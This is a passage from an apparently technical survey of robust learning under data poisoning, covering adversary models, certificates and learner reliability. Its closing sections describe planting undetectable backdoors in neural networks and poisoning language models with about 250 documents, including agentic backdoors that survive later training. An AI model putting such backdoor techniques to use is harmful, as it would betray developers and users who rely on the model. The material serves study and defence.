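Higher moments help here too. Sum-of-squares proofs for the t-th moments reduce the error to order α^(−1/t), but the running time grows like d^O(t). For α = 1%, ignoring constants, the error is about 10 for t = 2 and 3.2 for t = 4. Diakonikolas and colleagues extended this guarantee to all subgaussian distributions. They also applied their theorem to clustering a mixture of k equally large groups, where the learner can treat any one group as the clean data, with α = 1/k, and the rest as corruption. They concluded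 that separating groups with different means is computationally no harder for arbitrary subgaussian groups than for Gaussian ones, although many researchers had expected otherwise.

Regression is much harder when most of the data are corrupt. In 2019, two groups (Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari; Raghavendra and Yau) gave list-decodable algorithms for Gaussian points in d dimensions. These algorithms take time d^poly(1/α), where α is the fraction of clean data. A 2021 statistical query lower bound has the same form, so the exponent of d probably has to grow as α shrinks.

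The learner can output a single estimate instead of a list if even the bad points carry some information about μ. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, cites a 2025 paper by Diakonikolas, Kane, Liu and Pittas on *entangled* mean estimation. In this problem every point comes from a Gaussian with mean μ, but only a fraction α of the Gaussians have variance at most 1, and the others may have arbitrarily large variance. Their efficient algorithm outputs a single estimate whose error is nearly optimal and, for fixed α and d, tends to zero as the number of points grows.

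## Does it matter how much the adversary sees and what it may delete?

Unlike a malicious adversary, a nasty one sees the whole sample before it acts and can delete the genuine examples that would help the learner most, as it did with the night-ferry records in the customs example. A learner can usually make up for the adversary's view of the sample by collecting more data. Deletion adds at most about η to the error of a learner that works for every distribution, but it can make an easy problem intractable for a learner that relies on one known distribution.

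### Adversaries that see the sample

An *adaptive* adversary sees the sample before corrupting it, while an *oblivious* adversary must alter the distribution before the sample is drawn. In the oblivious version of nasty noise, the adversary may replace the distribution D with any D′ within total variation distance η of D, and the learner receives independent draws from D′.

Some adaptive attacks have no oblivious equivalent. Suppose the data are fair coin tosses and η is 1/2. An adaptive adversary can reverse whichever result is less common, so that the learner sees all heads half the time and all tails the other half. No single oblivious adversary can do this, because the learner would then see independent draws from one distribution. But one oblivious adversary can make every toss heads and another can make them all tails. The adaptive attack is a random choice between these two, so it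 does no more damage than the worse of them.

Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that this kind of simulation is always possible if the learner collects m examples, more than the n it needs, and trains on a random n of them. The adversary must corrupt the larger sample without knowing which examples the learner will use. This new learner succeeds against the adaptive adversary almost as often as the original learner succeeds against the oblivious one. The theorem covers flipped labels, added points, deletions and arbitrary replacements, and the new learner is efficient if the original was.

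The proof shows that once a small random part of the corrupted sample is revealed, a small random subsample of the rest behaves almost like a set of independent draws. In the coin example, one revealed toss is enough, because it determines all the others. Each possible outcome of the revealed part corresponds to an oblivious attack, so the adaptive attack is close to a random mixture of oblivious ones.

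The larger sample has size

m = O(n⁴(ln k)²/ε⁴),

where k is the number of values that a given point can have after corruption and ε is the permitted change in the probability of success. For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, m is about 5 × 10¹⁵ if the adversary can only flip binary labels, and about 5 × 10¹⁹ if it can replace a 100-bit example with any other. The theorem therefore shows what is possible in polynomial time, but it is not a practical recipe at these sizes.

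### Where seeing the sample helps

Some increase in the sample size is unavoidable. Suppose a distribution takes an unknown number of equally likely values, and the learner estimates that number by counting repeats. A sample of 6,000 draws contains about 18 matching pairs if there are a million values and about 36 if there are half a million. An adaptive adversary that may delete 1% of the draws can remove one member of every pair, leaving no repeats in either case. An oblivious adversary can't target these pairs because it doesn't know which values will repeat. Blanc and Valiant proved that, for a domain of M values, about √M draws are enough against oblivious deletion, but adaptive deletion raises the requirement to about M, up to logarithmic factors.

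The same example shows why subsampling works. A million draws from a million values contain about 500,000 matching pairs, and deleting 1% of the draws removes fewer than a tenth of those pairs. A random subsample of 6,000 draws therefore still contains nearly the usual number of matching pairs.

Seeing the sample also helps an adversary that can only add points. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) studies how many samples it takes to distinguish a d-dimensional Gaussian with mean zero from one whose mean has length at least α, when both have variance 1 in every direction. A simple test measures the squared length of the sum of the points. In 10,000 dimensions, the sum of 400 points with mean zero has a squared length of about 4 million, and a mean of length 1 would add 160,000. An adaptive adversary, which sees the sample, can add about 410,000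 by planting one point of typical length, 100, in the same direction as the sum, which is enough to cause a false alarm. An oblivious adversary doesn't know that direction, and one point of the same length usually adds only about 10,000.

Better tests exist, but the adaptive adversary keeps its advantage. Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible test against it needs

max(√d/α², dη²/α⁴)

samples. The formula for oblivious adversaries is more complicated and often gives a smaller number. For d = 10,000, α = 0.01 and η = 0.5%, ignoring constants and logarithms, the test needs about 25 million samples against an adaptive adversary and about one million against an oblivious one.

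Canonne and colleagues point out that if oblivious adversaries are weaker, keeping training data secret could be a partial defence against poisoning. For this problem, however, secrecy seems to help only a tester with unlimited computing time. The test that needs fewer samples against oblivious adversaries is not efficient, and low-degree algorithms need as many samples against an oblivious adversary as the formula for adaptive adversaries gives. An efficient test achieves that number against adaptive adversaries. An earlier reduction from finding a clique hidden in a random graph also suggests that efficient tests can't use fewer samples. Estimating the mean, instead of testing whether it is zero, takes on the order of d/α² samples against either adversary, even with unlimited time.

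Blanc and Valiant's bound becomes infinite if the adversary can choose planted points from an infinite domain. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, showed that some dependence on the size of the domain is unavoidable. They constructed a class of distributions that a learner can estimate when an oblivious adversary adds points, but not when an adaptive one does, even with unlimited samples and time. Ben-David and colleagues had proved in 2023 that every distribution class learnable from clean data remains learnable under oblivious additions, but that oblivious deletions can make such a class unlearnable. These classes are contrived, but they show that corruption can do more harm when the learner must estimate a distribution than when it must learn a classification rule, because classes of finite VC dimension remain learnable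 to within order η even under nasty noise.

### Deleting examples when the distribution is unknown

In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc and colleagues examined what an adversary gains from being able to delete examples when the task is to learn a classification rule. A malicious adversary is partly adaptive, because it knows the examples so far but not the later ones. Blanc and Valiant proved that this limited view changes the sample size only polynomially. A more important difference from nasty noise is that a malicious adversary can't choose which examples to replace, so in effect it can only add examples.

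Deletion does limited harm to a distribution-free learner. Suppose a nasty adversary removes all the night-ferry passengers from the customs data and adds invented records. The remaining genuine records are what the official would have seen if the ferry did not exist. A distribution-free learner must also work on that distribution of travellers, and it can treat the invented records as malicious noise. At worst, its rule has error ε on the other travellers and is wrong about every ferry passenger.

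In general, the adversary removes a share η of the clean distribution and leaves a share 1 − η. A learner with error ε on what is left has an error of at most ε(1 − η) + η on the whole. This argument applies to an oblivious adversary, and subsampling extends it to nasty noise. Blanc and colleagues conclude that if a class has an efficient distribution-free learner with error ε under malicious noise at rate η, it also has one with error at most

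1.01(ε(1 − η) + η)

under nasty noise at the same rate. The 1.01 can be any constant above 1.

The conversion gives an error close to the best possible under nasty noise. At η = 5%, the best deterministic rule under malicious noise has error 5.26%. Ignoring the factor 1.01, the formula turns this into 10%, which is also the best possible error for a deterministic rule under nasty noise.

This theorem allows general methods to be carried over from malicious to nasty noise. One is Kearns and Li's method of drawing small samples until one is clean. Another is *boosting*, which combines many rules that are only slightly better than guessing into an accurate one. Nobody had previously shown that either method extends to nasty noise.

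### Deleting examples when the distribution is known

A learner built for one distribution might fail if a nasty-noise adversary deletes every example of one kind. Blanc and colleagues proved that, if one-way functions exist, then for every constant r, however large, there is a class of rules on uniformly distributed inputs, and a noise rate η, such that an efficient learner achieves high accuracy under malicious noise at rate η, but no efficient learner achieves even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r.

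Each rule in the class depends on a secret key. For most inputs, the *value side*, the label is the output of a pseudorandom function with that key, so nobody can predict it efficiently without the key. The other inputs, the *key side*, are divided into blocks. All inputs in a block have the same label, which is one bit of a codeword from which a learner can find the key.

Suppose a sample of a million examples includes 20,000 from the key side, or 20 for each of 1,000 bits. To attack a bit that equals 1, a malicious adversary can plant 20 examples labelled 0 in that bit's block. But the genuine examples are still there, so the block contains many examples with each label. The learner can therefore detect the false data and treat the bit as erased. A nasty adversary can relabel all 20 genuine examples, which changes the 1 to a 0 and leaves no conflicting labels for the learner to detect.

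Each codeword in the code has very few 1s, say ten out of 1,000. A nasty adversary can turn every 1 into a 0 by changing 200 examples, or 0.02% of the sample. The key side then looks the same for every key, so the learner can only guess the labels on the value side.

Erasing bits does much less damage. If a share p of the bits are 1s, a suitable code can withstand the erasure of nearly a share

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

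of its bits. An efficient algorithm can then list the few codewords that fit the remaining bits, and the learner can test the corresponding keys on the value side. For p = 1%, H(p) is about 8%. A malicious adversary would therefore have to erase about 80 bits, which takes 1,600 planted examples, eight times as many as the nasty adversary needs.

The construction must also turn these sparse codewords into keys that look uniformly random. It uses a *randomness extractor*, a function that combines an uneven random string with a short random seed to produce nearly uniform bits. The seed is part of the rule and is short enough for the learner to try every possible seed.

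The ratio between the two noise rates is about H(p)/p, which grows only like log₂(1/p). A ratio of 100 requires p to be about 2^(−99), so the largest separations occur at noise rates too low to corrupt a single example in any real dataset. The size of the key side also affects how well a simple learner can do. With the constants that Blanc and colleagues chose, the key side covers about half of all inputs, and a learner that labels every input there 0 and guesses elsewhere is right about 75% of the time. With a key side of 2%, as in the example, the figure falls to 51%.

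The class is also artificial. For halfspaces on Gaussian points, efficient learners achieve error of order η under both malicious and nasty noise. Blanc and colleagues leave open which conditions on a class would keep the two tolerable noise rates close.

### Learners that ignore contradictory examples

The learner in this construction treats conflicting labels as evidence of tampering, but in many other learners they cancel out. For example, if a learner averages yx over the data, the pair (x, +1) and (x, −1) adds zero to the sum. Blanc and colleagues say that a learner *ignores contradictory examples* if adding such a pair never changes its output.

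Even on a fixed distribution, if an efficient learner of this kind tolerates malicious noise at rate η, then for any constant c < 1/2 there is an efficient learner that tolerates nasty noise at rate cη with almost the same error.

A malicious adversary can effectively delete a genuine example by planting a copy with the opposite label. To imitate one replacement by a nasty adversary, it needs two planted examples, one to cancel the old example and one to serve as the new one. With 50 planted examples among 1,000, it can cancel 25 ferry passengers and invent 25 other travellers. So a learner that withstands every malicious attack at a rate of 5% must withstand nasty attacks at almost 2.5%. The malicious adversary would have to see the whole sample to know which examples to cancel, but by Blanc and Valiant's theorem, the learner can make up for this with more data.

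If one-way functions exist, the factor of two is the best possible. The proof uses another class with a key side and a value side, but this time the key side is slightly larger than η, and the code can be decoded even if almost half its bits are flipped. Suppose η is 1% and 110 of 10,000 examples fall on the key side. A nasty adversary can replace 55 of them, only 0.55% of the sample, with copies of the other 55 that have the opposite labels. Every genuine example left on the key side then has a copy that contradicts it, so the key side gives no information about the key. A malicious adversary can't remove genuine examples, and at a rate of 1% it can plant only about 100 examples, too few to cancel the roughly 109 genuine ones on the key side.

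The learner must also prevent the adversary from concentrating on a few blocks. In a block with 20 genuine examples, 21 planted ones with the wrong label would win a majority vote. Blanc and colleagues' learner therefore chooses each bit at random, favouring the label that still leads after contradictory pairs cancel. The larger the lead, the more strongly the learner favours that label. If the wrong label leads by one example, the learner still chooses correctly 47.5% of the time. The adversary needs 40 planted examples in that block to guarantee a wrong choice. Across the whole key side, 100 planted examples can make only about 46% of the bits wrong on average, few enough for the code to produce a short list of possible keys.

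### Making a learner more reliable

Theorists had studied nasty noise for 26 years before anyone showed an efficient way to make an unreliable learner reliable under it. Blanc and colleagues needed such a method because the sample size in Blanc and Valiant's theorem grows like 1/ε⁴. If the learner may fail only once in a million attempts, this factor alone is 10²⁴.

With clean data, the standard method is to train on several separate samples and keep the rule that does best on a *hold-out set* of examples that none of the training runs used. If each run fails half the time, all 20 of 20 runs fail only about once in a million attempts. A nasty adversary can defeat this method because it sees the training samples and the hold-out set together and can use what it knows about one to corrupt the other.

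Blanc and colleagues show this with a class of two rules, one that labels everything positive and one that labels everything negative. Their learner finds the correct label by majority vote and usually outputs the correct rule, but with probability about ε it outputs a bad rule that is correct only on a certain list of inputs. The list comes from the training data, which can contain special inputs that each encode a list of ordinary inputs.

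The adversary replaces some examples with a special, correctly labeled input that lists every ordinary input in the original sample, including those in the hold-out set. Any bad rule trained on this input makes no mistakes on the hold-out set, though it is wrong on at least 99% of the distribution. The test therefore can't be used to distinguish such a rule from a perfect one, and the chance of selecting a bad rule stays at about ε however many times the learner runs.

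The new algorithm divides the sample randomly into k groups and trains one rule on each. It keeps all k rules and picks one at random to label each new input, so its error is the average of their errors.

The k errors are not independent, because the adversary can coordinate its attacks on the groups, but their average is still unlikely to be much higher than ε. Suppose the adversary could make it much higher with some small probability δ. Conditional on this happening, the distribution of a randomly chosen group before corruption is still close to that of an ordinary sample, differing by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2k)) in total variation distance. The same bound holds for the change in the distribution of the number of examples that the adversary may corrupt in the group. The adversary could therefore use the same attack on a single run and raise its expected error above ε, which contradicts the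 original learner's guarantee.

The method needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/a² groups, where δ is the failure probability and a is the acceptable increase in error. For a failure probability of one in a million and an increase of one percentage point, that is about 140,000 runs, ignoring constants, compared with 20 for clean data. Because the method averages the rules, failed runs add to the final error. It therefore can't correct for a learner that produces a useless rule half the time, whereas a hold-out test could if the data were clean.

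## Can poisoning be certified against or detected efficiently?

In a *targeted* attack, the adversary wants one particular prediction, such as approval of their own loan application. A classifier can get that case wrong and still have a low error rate, and cleaning methods such as DBSCAN and SEVER give no guarantee about single predictions. A *certificate* is a proof that no poisoning within a stated budget can change a given prediction or push the loss above a given level. Finding the best possible certificate is NP-hard even for linear classifiers, but a learner designed for certification can provide weaker ones efficiently.

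### How many labels must an attacker change?

In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025), Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues consider an attacker who can change only training labels and wants a test point to receive a chosen label. They define the *robustness* of the dataset as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits every training example and gives the test point the chosen label. This equals the fewest mistakes a linear classifier can make on the original data while giving the test point that label. They prove that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete.

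The proof is another reduction from vertex cover. For a triangle with vertices A, B and C, a slightly amended version of the reduction gives these points:

| Point | Coordinates | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0, 0) | −1 |
| B | (0, 1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| C | (0, 0, 1, 0) | −1 |
| Edge AB | (1, 1, 0, 1) | +1 |
| Edge BC | (0, 1, 1, 1) | +1 |
| Edge AC | (1, 0, 1, 1) | +1 |
| Origin, three copies | (0, 0, 0, 0) | +1 |
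| Test point | (0, 0, 0, 1) | The attacker wants −1 |

The weights (−1, −1, −1, 3) with threshold 0 fit all the training points, but they label the test point +1.

Because the origin is positive, the threshold cannot be above 0. Suppose the test point, A and B are all negative. Then the first, second and fourth weights are each below the threshold, and so is their sum, because the threshold is not positive. The point for edge AB must therefore be negative. So for every edge, the attacker has to flip either the edge's own label or the label of one of its endpoints. Flipping an endpoint is never worse, because it also covers the other edges at that vertex. The smallest number of flips is therefore the size of the smallest vertex cover, which is 2 for the triangle. After the attacker flips A and B, the weights (3, 3, −1, −1) with threshold 0 fit all the training points and label the test point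 −1.

Gupta and colleagues' proof sketch omits the copies of the origin, so it works only for hyperplanes through the origin. If the threshold is free, the weights (1, 1, 1, 1) with threshold 1.5 fit the other six training points and label the test point −1 without any flips. Adding one copy of the origin for each vertex of the graph repairs the proof, because flipping all the copies takes as many flips as flipping every vertex.

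Robustness is also hard to approximate. The halfspace that makes the fewest mistakes must give the test point one of the two labels, so the smaller of the two labels' robustness values equals the fewest mistakes any halfspace can make. Feldman and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to tell whether this minimum is at most 1% of the examples or at least 49%, and the same holds for any smaller positive constant in place of 1%. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the robustness within any constant factor.

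Gupta and colleagues' program, RobustRange, therefore computes upper and lower bounds on robustness. For the upper bound, it trains a linear classifier on the data plus many copies of the test point with the chosen label, then counts the classifier's mistakes on the original data. For the lower bound, it splits the data into parts, finds the exact robustness of each part by integer programming and adds up the results. The sum is a lower bound because a classifier that fits all the data must fit every part.

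On 15 datasets with 1,335 to 80,136 training examples, the upper bound averaged between 1% and 32% of the examples. In one case, changing two training labels was enough for some linear classifier to classify a handwritten 0 as a 4. The lower bounds were much weaker and averaged more than one label on only four of the datasets. For census data, the lower bound averaged 87 labels and the upper bound 2,542. Small parts of high-dimensional data can add nothing to the lower bound because they are easy to fit. In 768 dimensions, for example, a linear classifier can fit any labels on 768 points in general position, whatever label it must give the test point.

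An attacker may be able to fool a particular learner with fewer label changes than the robustness. In the customs example, all 40 night-ferry passengers were smugglers, so the attacker has to change 40 labels before a rule can fit all the data and clear the next night-ferry passenger. But a learner that minimises mistakes will clear that passenger after 21 changes, because most of the ferry records are then labelled "innocent". In other cases, changing enough labels for some classifier to fit the data and give the test point the attacker's chosen label doesn't make an ordinary learner choose that classifier. When Gupta and colleagues made the label changes behind their upper bounds and retrained, the test point received the chosen label 17% of the time on the digits but almost always on a dataset of tweets.

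### Exact certificates for small models

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) certifies the outcome of a specific training procedure. It writes the attacker's changes, every gradient step and the final predictions as a single optimisation problem, with a yes-or-no variable for each example the attacker may alter and constraints that define the weights after each step in terms of the weights before it. A solver then looks for the changes that cause the most test errors. Each solution it finds is a working attack, and it also keeps an upper bound on the damage any attack could do. The certificate is exact when the best attack found does as much damage as the upper bound allows. If time runs out first, the upper bound is still valid.

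The experiments used linear models with at most ten features and 80 to 320 training examples, with a limit of one hour per problem. On a dataset of 100 points, the solver could prove it had found the worst attack only when the attacker could flip at most five labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five points out of 100, and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. Each certificate holds only for one set of starting weights and one order of the data. Faster methods, which track a range of possible values for each weight during training, could not certify any accuracy above 0% on these datasets.

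Bounds on the total loss are easier to compute. In 2017 Jacob Steinhardt, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang studied learners that remove outliers and then minimise a convex loss. Finding the strongest attack is a difficult nested problem, because the attacker must maximise the loss that remains after the learner has chosen the best weights. An attacker who could choose the planted points after seeing the weights would do at least as much damage, so the loss in that easier problem is an upper bound, which convex optimisation can minimise. Their bounds were approximate and applied to the overall loss, not to individual predictions.

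### Learners designed for certification

Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed dividing the training data into k parts, training a separate classifier on each part and letting the classifiers vote. The rule that assigns an example to a part must depend only on the example itself, so that adding an example does not move the others. A planted example then affects only one part and can change at most one vote. Suppose 50 classifiers vote 36 to 14. Ten planted examples can reduce this to 26 to 24 at worst, which leaves the prediction unchanged, while eleven could produce a tie. If the attacker can replace examples, each replacement may affect two parts, so the prediction is certified against only five replacements.

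This certificate requires only counting votes, and it works for any type of classifier. But even a unanimous vote of k classifiers can't certify a prediction against k/2 planted examples. To certify a prediction when an attacker plants 500 of 50,000 examples (1%), the learner must split the data into more than 1,000 parts, each with fewer than 50 examples. Kearns and Li's method of drawing small samples until one is clean has a similar limitation.

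A vote certifies that the poisoning did not change the prediction, but the prediction may still be wrong. In 2022 Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues defined *robustly reliable* learners, which certify that a prediction is correct. Such a learner outputs a label and a number k for each input, and the label is guaranteed to be correct if the target function belongs to the class being learned and at most k training examples are corrupted (Blum and Saless, 2025, *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*).

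The target rule disagrees only with corrupted examples. If every rule that gives the input a different label disagrees with at least 40 examples, then none of them can be the target unless at least 40 examples are corrupted. The largest valid k is therefore one less than Gupta and colleagues' robustness for the opposite label. Computing this k for halfspaces is NP-hard in general, but Balcan and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm for hyperplanes through the origin when the points follow a log-concave distribution.

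Given the 40 clean ferry records, the learner labels the next ferry passenger a smuggler with k = 39. If an attacker relabels 21 of the records, the learner outputs "innocent" with k = 20. This label is wrong, but it doesn't contradict the guarantee, which covers at most 20 corrupted examples. An official who suspects that up to 50 records are corrupted should not rely on either prediction.

These guarantees are empty for very flexible classes, because rules that fit all the data can disagree about almost any new input. Blum and Saless therefore also assume a limit on the target's complexity. For rules on a line, complexity can be measured by the number of times the label changes from left to right. Suppose the points 1 to 4 are positive and 5 to 8 are negative. The simplest rule that fits them changes once, between 4 and 5, and labels 2.5 positive. A rule that labels 2.5 negative and makes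 at most one mistake has to change at least three times. So if at most one example is corrupted and the target changes fewer than three times, 2.5 must be positive. If two examples may be corrupted, the learner has to abstain, because a rule that changes once, just after 2, labels 2.5 negative and makes only two mistakes.

The original method for an arbitrary class retrains the classifier for every new input. For rules on a line, the learner can instead compute two tables in advance, one counting from the left and one from the right, and combine them at each new input. Each table lists the fewest mistakes possible for each number of changes.

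Blum and Saless also consider complexity measures based on the margin. If every point must lie at least r from the decision boundary, no rule can fit two points with opposite labels that are less than 2r apart. Finding the fewest examples to discard so that no such pair remains is a vertex cover problem on a bipartite graph, because each edge joins a positive point to a negative one. This problem can be solved in polynomial time by finding the largest possible set of edges that share no vertices. When a new input arrives, the learner only has to update this set, not recompute it.

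### Could computational hardness protect the learner?

The certificates above hold against attackers with unlimited computing power. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, proved that polynomial-time poisoning attacks exist against any deterministic learner. The attacks can target any bad outcome that is efficient to check, such as an error on a particular test input. If the outcome has a constant probability when the learner trains on m clean examples, an attack can make it almost certain by replacing on the order of √m of them with other correctly labelled examples. This limits how far a learner can rely, as encryption does, on attackers having limited time.

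The √m comes from ordinary random variation between samples. Suppose half of all travellers are over 40, and the bad outcome occurs when more than half of a sample of 10,000 are over 40. The number over 40 has a standard deviation of 50, which is half of √10,000. By replacing up to 150 younger travellers with older ones, the attacker can make the outcome about 99.9% likely. For a million examples, √m is 1,000, or 0.1% of the data. The attack also works *online*, where the attacker decides whether to replace each example before seeing later ones.

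The theorem is consistent with the guarantees that learners trained on large samples have error of order η. It doesn't cover high overall error, which is extremely unlikely for such learners on clean data, but it may well cover a mistake on one borderline input.

Computational hardness can protect the learner in some artificial tasks. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs such a task by modifying a natural learning problem, but it considers altered test inputs, not poisoned training data. For example, if every genuine input comes with a digital signature, an efficient attacker can't produce a valid signature for an altered input. The paper also proves that any nontrivial protection of this type requires computational hardness, and it leaves open whether natural tasks such as image classification allow it. Signing training records would also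 keep out forgeries, but it wouldn't keep out genuine records that an attacker selects for their effect.

### Backdoors in neural networks

Neural networks have no general guarantee of efficient learning, even from clean data. A network of polynomial size can compute a pseudorandom function, so if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn every such network. Training often works well in practice, but no known theorem guarantees this for the networks people use. Research on poisoning therefore tends to focus on specific attacks, especially *backdoors*. A network with a backdoor behaves normally except on inputs that the attacker has altered in a particular way or that contain a particular *trigger*.

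Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. One version works for any model, assuming secure digital signatures, but is undetectable only to a defender who can query the model and can't inspect its internals. Another version is undetectable even to a defender who has all the weights and the training data. It covers two simple types of network, and relies on the hardness of lattice problems for one and of finding a hidden clique in a random graph for the other. Here the trainer leaves the data unchanged and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The theorems are therefore about the risk of using a model that someone else trained, not about poisoned data.

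Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to a class of deep networks. Even a defender with unlimited computing power can't reliably distinguish these backdoored networks from honest ones. Given any input, the backdoor's owner can find a very different one that produces almost the same output. Nobody else can find such pairs efficiently if standard lattice assumptions hold. The 2022 lattice-based construction lacks this property. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, an efficient attacker who doesn't know its backdoor can find even stronger harmful alterations than the owner can.

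An attacker who can only poison data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors introduced only through the labels of poisoned examples. To install such a backdoor, the training procedure has to learn a rule for which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples of triggers and non-triggers can learn the same rule by running the same procedure. A rule that is too hard for an efficient defender to learn is therefore also too hard to install efficiently by poisoning.

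Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker's and the defender's success rates rose together. When learning the trigger meant solving a problem closely related to LWE, both stayed at chance. The theorem assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which may be hard to collect. It does not show how to detect that a model has a backdoor.

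### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor that no test can detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, adapt *self-correction*, a technique from the 1980s for using programs that are wrong on some inputs. Suppose the correct answer to an input x is a·x (mod 97) for some unknown vector a. A model M is right on 99% of inputs, but an attacker has made it wrong on the particular x that matters. The defender picks a random vector u and computes

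M(x + u) − M(u) (mod 97).

The inputs x + u and u are each uniformly random, so the chance that the model is wrong on at least one of them is at most 2%. If it is right on both, its output on x + u minus its output on u equals a·x. If the defender repeats this with new random vectors and takes the most common answer, an error becomes very unlikely.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use similar methods when the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function of real-valued inputs. They also cover yes-or-no functions made up of a limited number of parity functions, each with substantial weight, such as shallow decision trees. The defender only has to query the model, but the methods depend on assumptions about the true labels, and they show that no such defence can work for every distribution. Averaging the model's answers near a given input would not be enough, because the attacker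 can corrupt the answers throughout that neighbourhood.

### How many documents does it take to poison a language model?

Developers train language models on more web text than anyone can check, so an attacker may be able to plant documents without access to the developer's systems. One route into the training data, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), is content that third parties add to web pages.

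Before 2025, studies of this threat usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, instead fixed the number of planted documents. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Half of the models trained on about 20 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The others, with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on half or twice as many. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's training data to teach it to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

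The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in *fine-tuning*, which trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack succeeded.

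Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. Further training on clean data gradually weakened a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model in 161 separate runs to take an unwanted action under certain conditions. The attack failed in every run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and even in runs where 750 made up 49% of the data, but it often succeeded with about 1,000 or more. This also suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, although the amount of clean data varied only by a factor of four. The threshold is several times higher than 250, so it probably depends on the behaviour and the type of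 training.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that backdoors can survive later training on clean data. They pretrained models on a dataset of 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of it poisoned, then trained them to carry out tasks on a computer. With one type of trigger, at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's behaviour on 13% of test prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% for one with 1.7 billion and 93% for one with 4 billion. With another type, the figures were 2%, 4% and 11%. In a single series of runs with the second type, cutting the poison to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, reduced success from 20% to 1.4%. The amount of poison therefore strongly affects this behaviour, but the size of the dataset stayed the same, so the test cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share.

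Larger models are not always easier to poison. In *ToxScreen* (2026), an attack that caused misclassification worked almost perfectly on models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and well on one with 70 billion, but succeeded only 2 to 15% of the time on one with 8 billion. Another attack, which changed the sentiment of the output, worked at 8 and 12 billion parameters and failed completely at 7 and 70 billion.

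### Numbers and fractions

Most of the theory of learning from corrupted data measures corruption by the fraction η of examples that are corrupted. For the largest models in Souly and colleagues' experiments, η was about 1.6 in a million. A guarantee that the error on clean data is of order η would still permit the backdoor. The trigger phrase almost never appears in ordinary text, so a model could misbehave every time it sees the phrase and have almost no error on clean data.

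The customs example suggests why more clean data may not help. Suppose an attacker invents 50 records of innocent travellers on a ferry that does not exist. No genuine record will contradict them, whether the official has 1,000 or a million, because no genuine traveller came by that ferry. The attacker only has to plant enough records for the learner to pick up the pattern. But to change what the learner concludes about genuine night-ferry passengers, the attacker has to outnumber them, and their number grows with the sample.

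The fraction of corrupted data is still the natural quantity to use when measuring damage to a model's overall quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models with different shares ε of corrupted text and measured the relative increase in *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts clean text. The increase was roughly proportional to ε^a, with a non-integer exponent a that depended on the model's size and the length of training.

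In a simple theory, damage grows as ε^a with a = 2, because corruption moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and near the bottom of a smooth loss curve the loss grows with the square of the distance. Halder and colleagues proved that a fractional exponent requires a departure from this smooth behaviour. One possible cause is that rare examples carry much of the useful information. In a solvable regression model with such data, the learner limits the influence of extreme examples, and the best limit depends on the amount of poison. The exponent depends on a parameter q, which describes how rare the extreme values are. It is q/(q + 2) if the number of examples grows in proportion to the dimension and 2 − 2/q if examples are plentiful. For q = 4, these are 0.67 and 1.5, so cutting the poison tenfold reduces the damage about 5-fold in the first case and 32-fold in the second.

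To protect individual predictions from a fixed number of planted documents, a certificate has to be stated as a number of documents. Voting provides such a certificate, but for language models it requires training many models, each on a small share of the data. To certify even a unanimous prediction against 250 planted documents, a developer would need at least 501 separately trained models. If these models shared the 260 billion training tokens of the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, each would get about 519 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth the size of the original.
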